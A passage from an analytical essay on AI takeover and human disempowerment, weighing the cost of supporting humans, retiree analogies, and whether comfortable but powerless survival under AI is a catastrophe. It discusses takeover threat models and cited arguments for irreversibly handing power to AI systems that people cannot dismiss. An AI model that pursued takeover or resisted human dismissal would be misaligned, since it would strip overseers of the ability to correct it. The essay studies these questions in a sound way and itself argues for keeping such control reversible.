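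### The price while industry is still on Earth

Christiano and Greenblatt compare the cost of supporting people with everything an AI civilisation might eventually own, but a company or state deciding whether to help people this year would compare that cost with what it has now.

Providing cooled shelters and food grown under lamps for eight billion people would take about 88 terawatts, more than four times as much power as humanity uses now. The table shows how this burden would shrink as the economy grew, both if everyone shared it and if a single AI with a tenth of the world's energy supplied it all.

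| Energy use of the economy | Share needed if everyone pays | Share needed if one AI with a tenth of the energy pays |
|---|---|---|
| 60 times today's | 7% | 73% |
| 360 times today's | 1.2% | 12% |
| 10,000 times today's | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| The Sun's entire output | Two parts in ten trillion | Two parts in a trillion |

By the time energy use had grown 360-fold, waste heat could have driven most people into shelters. Running those shelters would take 1.2% of the AI systems' combined energy, which they could spare if they shared the burden. An AI that held a tenth of the energy and acted alone would have to give up 12% of its share. If it reinvested everything else, it would end up permanently about 12% smaller than it could have been. The gap would not keep widening, because the shelters' energy needs would stay fixed while the economy grew. But an AI with only 1% of the world's energy could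 not shelter everybody even if it used all of it.

Most people would therefore need help at a time when providing it took around a billion times the share of resources in the optimistic calculations. Limiting heat, or moving industry into space sooner, would take fewer resources than building shelters for everyone, but somebody would still have to enforce the limit on heat.

Nesov accepts that the wish to preserve humanity has to appear while there is still something to preserve. In the discussion of his post, he suggests that a stingy superintelligence could scan everyone and restore them when convenient. It could even let humanity die and later rebuild it from genetic data and the internet, with AI systems playing the parts of humans in the first new society. He concedes that this would kill everyone now living, so it would satisfy his premise that humanity has a future without giving anyone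 alive today a comfortable life.

Some of the other gains from harming people early would be small. Soares recalls that burning the plants and animals on a square metre of land releases about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area, though he had not checked the figure for years. That much energy might tempt an AI to destroy the biosphere in the middle of a war, but probably not otherwise.

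Human benefactors would face the same timing problem, because many people could lose their wages long before charity could make them rich. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* considers donors whose wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold before they could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That would take about 16 years if their wealth doubled every year, but almost 380 years at ordinary growth of 3% a year.

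### Living like retirees

Hanson compares disempowered humans to retirees, many of whom rely on their own savings and homes rather than charity. In his post on Overcoming Bias, he describes a future in which humans own only a small part of a huge robot economy, but their property still buys them a comfortable place from which to watch it.

In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson later described a talk he gave to about 70 retired people. They liked the analogy, but many thought only empathy stopped younger people from killing them and taking their property. Hanson thinks younger people also have economic reasons not to do this, and the security of human property would depend on how far those reasons applied to AI systems.

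A participant in another online debate lists three reasons why the young don't rob the old. Young people expect to grow old themselves, they love their parents, and they would find it hard to organise against people who have accumulated so much power. AI systems would never become human, might feel nothing like a child's love for a parent, and could probably organise much more easily than young people. They might still refrain from robbing humans for Assadi's reason, the fear of being robbed next. The analogy works better if AI systems also expect to become obsolete, because an older model that will soon be unable to compete with newer ones has much the same interest in keeping savings safe as a human does.

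The comparison with retirees also leaves out that many of them depend heavily on public pensions, which governments pay from taxes on people who still work. Retirees keep those pensions partly by voting in large numbers. In an automated economy, someone with no savings would need a similar pension but wouldn't have the voting power to protect it. The analogy is therefore less convincing for the many people who own almost nothing than for those who already own a good deal.

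### What changes without a takeover

Much of this debate, like Greenblatt's estimates, assumes a takeover. His definition excludes cases in which AI systems gain power through payments and trades that they mostly honour, and people might lose influence this way in gradual disempowerment.

Without a takeover, many AI systems might still be trying to serve people, so they should be more likely to care at least slightly about them. MacAskill puts the chance that humanity survives past 2100, if disempowered, at more than 50% and perhaps 80% or more. He thinks people would feel fine about the change in most such scenarios. The absence of a takeover would also mean that nobody needed to kill large numbers of people to seize power. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average, leaving aside futures where industrial expansion had already caused extinction.

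An AI assistant that served its owner faithfully might care a great deal about that person and not at all about anyone else. Loyal AI systems could therefore look after their owners very well while neglecting everyone who had no AI of their own. People with little property would depend on the owners' generosity, or on whether developers had also trained the systems to care about strangers.

Companies and states with rivals would also find restraint harder than a single ruler would. They could compete on a crowded Earth for decades, and supporting people would be most expensive during that time. An AI that took over quickly might pass through this stage in a few years.

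Nesov suggests a way the stage could last even longer. The first AI systems to match humans might worry that they couldn't align their own successors, and might press for a pause before anyone built superintelligence. During the pause they would be strong enough to fight people, but protecting people would still take more than a trivial share of their resources. One of his readers doubts that AI systems would care enough about keeping their present values to want a pause. If Nesov is right, the dangerous period would be long, but people would also have more time to negotiate.

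People would have the best chance of comfort if they had a secure claim to resources during the years when supporting them still took a large share of what was available. This could be a right to land, a share in automated companies or an income linked to rents. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that letting AI systems own property and make contracts would reduce the risk of war during this period. It would also help if industry moved into space early, if several AI systems with different origins cared about people in general, and if no two of them were close to war. Once AI systems had most of the Sun's energy and were at peace, even a little kindness from them could keep billions of people in comfort for a very long time.

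Disempowered humans are much less likely to live on in comfort if rival AI systems are racing on Earth, most people own nothing, and each system cares only about its owner or about winning. The promise of vast wealth later would do little for people during the race, because those willing to help might be too poor to do so, and those with enough money would fear losing to their rivals.

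## Whether comfortable survival without influence is still a catastrophe

Suppose the race on Earth ends before it kills anyone. The machines peacefully divide the stars among themselves, and some of them care enough about people to look after them. Everyone lives in comfort and without fear for as long as they want, but no human can change what the machines do with the rest of the universe. Some researchers would still call this an existential catastrophe, while others would call it a very good outcome.

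### What people would lose and what they would keep

Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe by lost potential. Nearly all of humanity's potential lies far from Earth, in the reachable galaxies, which Nesov numbers at roughly 4 billion in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. If humanity could have directed this whole cosmic endowment but ends up with a billionth of it, it keeps four galaxies and loses the rest. On the face of it, that is a drastic and permanent loss of potential, however pleasant life is in those four.

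Even a billionth of Bostrom's 10<sup>34</sup> years of human life is 10<sup>25</sup> years, or 10<sup>23</sup> lives of a century each, ten million times as many as he thought possible on Earth over the next billion years. If only the total amount of good life mattered, powerless people with four galaxies would have a much better future than a free humanity that never left Earth. The argument from potential is about resources, and influence matters in it because people need influence to put the resources to good use.

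Nesov thinks the people in the four galaxies would lose something too. A given amount of matter can do only so much computing, so someone who wanted to grow over millions of years into a mind as capable as the AI systems in charge might never have enough matter to do it. In the very distant future, usable energy will run low everywhere, and a small stock will support fewer people or shorter lives. That shortage would matter to people who could live for trillions of years, even though it is irrelevant to someone who expects to live for 80.

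Humanity might also have wasted the galaxies if it had kept control of them, which would make losing them less serious on the expected-value definition that Greaves leans towards. Suppose people had only a 1% chance of using the galaxies well and would otherwise have achieved almost nothing with them. Losing them would destroy nearly all of humanity's potential but little expected value.

### Whether value levels off

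Losing nearly all the galaxies means losing nearly all the value only if twice as many galaxies are worth twice as much. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, calls this a linear view. The essays use a higher estimate of 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

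MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the value of a future by comparing it with a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. If someone thinks a guaranteed future is as good as a 30% chance of the best one, that future is worth 30% of the best. They apply this to what Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls a "common-sense utopia", in which 100 billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, without war and with very little animal suffering. If this society never leaves the solar system, someone with a linear view of value has to rate it far below a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Many people would find that absurd, which suggests they think value levels off.

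The table compares a linear view with two views on which value levels off. On the latter two, *x* units of resources achieve *x*/(*x* + *h*) of the maximum value, where *h* is the amount that achieves half the maximum. Each galaxy has 100 billion stars.

| What people keep | Linear view | Half the value from one galaxy | Half the value from one star |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 2.5 × 10<sup>−21</sup> | 10<sup>−11</sup> | 50% |
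| Four galaxies | One billionth | 80% | Almost 100% |
| 1% of all galaxies | 1% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Keeping four galaxies therefore means losing either almost everything or almost nothing, depending on whether value levels off. MacAskill and Moorhouse think few plausible moral views level off in a way that would make the loss small. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and the curve is almost straight over such a small range. Value levels off in practice only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes.

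Even then, a future could easily fall short. If there are separate limits on how much good and bad things can count, a vast civilisation soon gets close to the limit on the good, and adding more good things can't make up for the bad. On one natural version of this view, spending as little as one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of all resources on bad things would lose at least half of the possible value. People in a small, happy territory might then have to care a great deal about whether machines elsewhere were causing suffering.

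This is a serious problem for any simple theory on which comfort is enough. But the argument assumes that people can rank all futures on a single numerical scale, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that not every reasonable moral view allows this. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) lists several theories that give little or no weight to the size of a civilization. Some people care about the average quality of life, some about the worst-off, and some only about people who already exist. By any of these standards, four galaxies of contented people could be about as good as four billion such galaxies. One participant in an online debate with Nesov said it would be no tragedy if 90% of the galaxy went to alien purposes, because guarantees for existing people matter more than creating additional happy ones.

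The argument from potential is therefore most persuasive to people who think it a great loss when good lives never begin. Nesov concludes that these people have no reason to hurry to build superintelligence. Even if each month of delay put a billionth of the cosmic endowment out of reach, waiting 1,000 years would lose only about one part in 80,000 of it. Nearly all the other existential risks over that period would come from humanity itself, and Nesov thinks that if people could enforce such a long pause, they could probably control those risks too. People alive today would lose the most from the wait, because they might die before AI produced medicine that could greatly extend their lives.

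### One person's lack of power and humanity's

In his November 2025 essay, Beren Millidge doubts that ordinary people would notice much difference if humanity lost its influence, because almost none of them have ever had any. If a typical worker quits, somebody similar takes the job. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, and the winner may ignore the promises that earned it. Nobody asked most people whether they wanted smartphones or whether their jobs should move abroad. Yet most people are reasonably happy and find meaning in their families, work and hobbies. Millidge asks why they should mind if the engineers and officials whose decisions shape their lives were AI systems instead of human strangers.

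This seems right as a description of individual lives, but a person without power can still benefit from belonging to a species that has some. Hardly any driver could do anything about leaded petrol, which companies began selling in the 1920s and which damaged children's brains. Scientists measured the harm, campaigners publicised it and governments banned the fuel one by one, until in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Similarly, ten million voters together decide an election, even though a single vote almost never changes the result. If machines made all the decisions, an ordinary day might feel much the same as now. People would notice the difference when something went badly wrong and they couldn't fix it even by acting together.

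Millidge would reply that humanity has little control over its direction even now. Values change between generations without anybody choosing how, and governments seem unable to do much about house prices or birth rates. If collective control is mostly an illusion, losing it matters less. But the phase-out of leaded petrol suggests that this control is real, though weak and slow. Control would also matter more in future, because people have usually been able to undo earlier generations' mistakes, whereas a bad division of the galaxies might be permanent.

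Contentment is also a poor guide to whether anything has been lost. Forethought points out that people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so that they were very satisfied with circumstances that were mediocre compared with what was possible. Contentment would be much better evidence if people had reached it honestly, with full knowledge of the alternatives. It would then be hard to name anyone who was worse off, apart from people who never came to exist.

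### Whether the machines' own lives would count

Even on a linear view, AI systems could gain what humanity loses. Matthew Barnett argued along these lines in January 2025, in a comment on a forum post by Kulveit and colleagues about their paper. Few people regret that the aristocracy lost its power, because most other people gained. AI systems may also have interests that deserve moral weight. Barnett compares them to children, who most people agree should grow up and pursue their own goals as long as they do so peacefully. He considers the line between biological and silicon minds arbitrary and thinks it is better to distinguish beings that can feel from those that can't.

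The comparison with the aristocracy works because the people who gained power could enjoy it. If AI systems feel nothing, nobody benefits when they inherit the galaxies. Skill at running an economy doesn't show that a system is conscious, and there is no reliable test for consciousness. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one of the same size, and that it would otherwise be worth nothing. If value is proportional to resources, giving it nearly all the galaxies would lose about 70% of the expected value. That is a very large loss, though smaller than the share of galaxies that people would give up.

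Conscious machines could also waste their resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the best uses of resources to be many times more valuable than typical ones, so a galaxy of machines leading pointless lives might be worth very little. In Davidson's scenario in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, people accept such waste, asking who they are to judge an AI that wants to make paperclips.

Definitions can't settle whether AI successors would be a loss. Baum and colleagues count any civilisation that traces back to today's people as human, even one led by machines, partly to avoid constantly asking whether it is still human. Nesov also includes minds that were never human, but excludes alien AI systems unless humanity's other descendants understand them properly and endorse them on reflection. Nesov's test is more useful here because it depends on whether people would approve of the successors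 once they understood them.

If AI systems can feel, keeping humans in charge could be a moral disaster. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) expects almost all future sentient beings to be digital, so a government that answered only to humans would exclude nearly everyone it affected. If 8 billion humans and 8 trillion AI systems each had one vote, humans would cast 0.1% of the votes and would have lost their influence through ordinary democracy. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people might own digital minds and treat them badly, or might give them full voting rights and so lose whatever is distinctively valuable about human values.

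### Whether AI would make better decisions

Davidson disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about how likely disempowerment is, and he also thinks they wrongly assume that handing decisions to AI is bad. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could be better in all these respects. He compares leaving humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Handing over decisions could even increase people's effective control over what happens to them. A patient who lets a surgeon operate gives up control of the scalpel but is much more likely to recover, which is what she wants.

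Bentham's Bulldog goes further and wants to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that change their values in response to moral arguments. People tend to ignore such arguments when the conclusions are strange or inconvenient, as they do with the suffering of wild animals. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future based on a compromise among reasonable moral views would be worth less than 10% of the best possible future, and that a future guided by no moral view, the likely result of leaving people in charge, would be worth less than 10% of the compromise future.

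If these guesses are right, human control would waste more than 99% of humanity's potential. The argument from potential can therefore support giving up power as easily as keeping it. But the guesses depend on AI systems being good at moral philosophy, and nobody can check an answer in ethics the way a computer checks a proof. Before handing over power, Bentham's Bulldog would want strong evidence that the systems weren't scheming, and would test them on lower-stakes work such as running a company.

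The comparison with a surgeon also leaves out that the patient can refuse the operation, find another surgeon, or sue if this one is careless. Suppose people get 90% of 1,000 major decisions right and later reverse 99% of their mistakes, leaving about one permanent mistake. An AI that gets 99.9% right also leaves about one if nobody can reverse its decisions. If the same AI worked for people who could reverse 99% of its mistakes, the chance of a permanent one would be only about 1%.

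People would also overturn some good decisions. Bentham's Bulldog points out that giving an amateur a veto over chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his play. If people wrongly reversed 1% of the AI's good decisions, they would add about ten mistakes, most of which they could correct later. The risk of such mistakes is a good reason not to give people a veto over every decision, but a much weaker reason not to let them dismiss the AI, since even an amateur who can't improve on Carlsen's moves can tell whether he keeps losing.

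### A contented reserve

In one scenario, people own the solar system forever and run it as they please, while AI systems use everything beyond it for purposes that people would think worthless even after long reflection. People live well but have no influence over what happens outside the solar system.

If value grows in proportion to the resources used, comfortable survival without influence curtails humanity's potential and is therefore an existential catastrophe. It would not be one if using the resources of more than one star added little value, or if the machines' lives were worth as much as human ones. The surviving humans couldn't tell from their surroundings which was the case. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and a large share of other resources while wise AI systems use the rest for important moral purposes, though from Earth this might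 look almost the same as the catastrophe.

### A guardian nobody can dismiss

A single AI could govern the whole cosmic endowment for people's benefit, listening to them and nearly always doing what they would want, but leaving them no way to remove it. The philosopher Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this would be a disaster however kind the AI was. He draws on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to respect their interests, even if it never interferes. On this account, a kind AI would still dominate people, as a kind owner still dominates a pet. Sparrow thinks the ultimate check on rulers is that their subjects can overthrow them, which people could not do to a superintelligence.

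An AI incapable of wanting to harm people might pass Pettit's test. But Sparrow warns that locking in its motives would also lock in any mistakes in its idea of people's interests.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning would make God's existence undesirable, since nobody could overthrow God either. Parents also dominate their children, and few people would want to abolish parenting. Luck then imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten its luxuries. An AI that could overrule people would stop the attack, and Luck thinks it would clearly be better to have than an AI that could not.

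Luck's examples show that domination is sometimes better than the alternative, but they are less helpful in judging an actual AI guardian. Luck's God is perfectly good by definition, and no developer can guarantee that of an AI. Parents lose most of their authority when their children grow up, whereas the guardian would keep its authority forever. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

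The definitions apply less clearly to the guardian than to the reserve. If the guardian understands what is valuable and always will, people have lost their freedom but perhaps very little else, since all the galaxies go to good uses. If it is slightly wrong about something important, most of the value may be lost, and nobody can correct the mistake. If there is an 80% chance that the guardian is good and a 20% chance that it wastes everything, the expected value of the future is 80% of the best possible. That could well be more than people would achieve by themselves, so appointing the guardian need not be a catastrophe on a definition based on expected value. Sienicki and Sienicki would still count it as an existential endpoint, because people could never regain their influence.

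### A delegation people can take back

In a final case, people vote to let AI systems run almost everything but keep a working procedure for dismissing them. For centuries, life might be exactly as it would be under the guardian. But people would still have influence, even if they never used it, and their potential would not be curtailed. They could change course if they learned that the systems were wrong about what makes a life go well, or that the machines inheriting the galaxies feel nothing.

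Bentham's Bulldog agrees that an early handover of power to AI systems should be reversible, perhaps through a legal process like a constitutional convention, but doubts that human control is any safer to start with, since people have often locked in harmful institutions too. People have locked in particular institutions, but if they keep power this century, they can generally still hand it over in the next. After a handover, whether AI systems would give power back depends on their goals, which people may have misjudged.

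Luck's story about the aliens shows that if people can dismiss the AI, those who want to attack could remove the system stopping them. A slow dismissal procedure, such as one requiring two large majorities ten years apart, would reduce this danger without making the delegation permanent.

People might also freely choose to make the delegation permanent. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody should be free to sell themselves into slavery, because that would use freedom to give up freedom. A permanent handover would be harder to justify than selling oneself, since it would also bind people born thousands of years later, who had no say. If everyone had thought carefully about the handover and the AI systems turned out to be wise, it might still be the best use of humanity's potential. But people who were sure the systems were wise would lose little by keeping a way to dismiss them.

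A right to dismiss AI systems gives people much less control if the systems can take irreversible actions before anyone exercises that right. Suppose they launch a spacecraft at 99% of the speed of light, and people decide 1,000 years later that its mission was a mistake. A stop command sent by radio would take another 99,000 years to reach it. To keep such a decision reversible, people would have to require before the launch that the spacecraft wait for new instructions on arrival.
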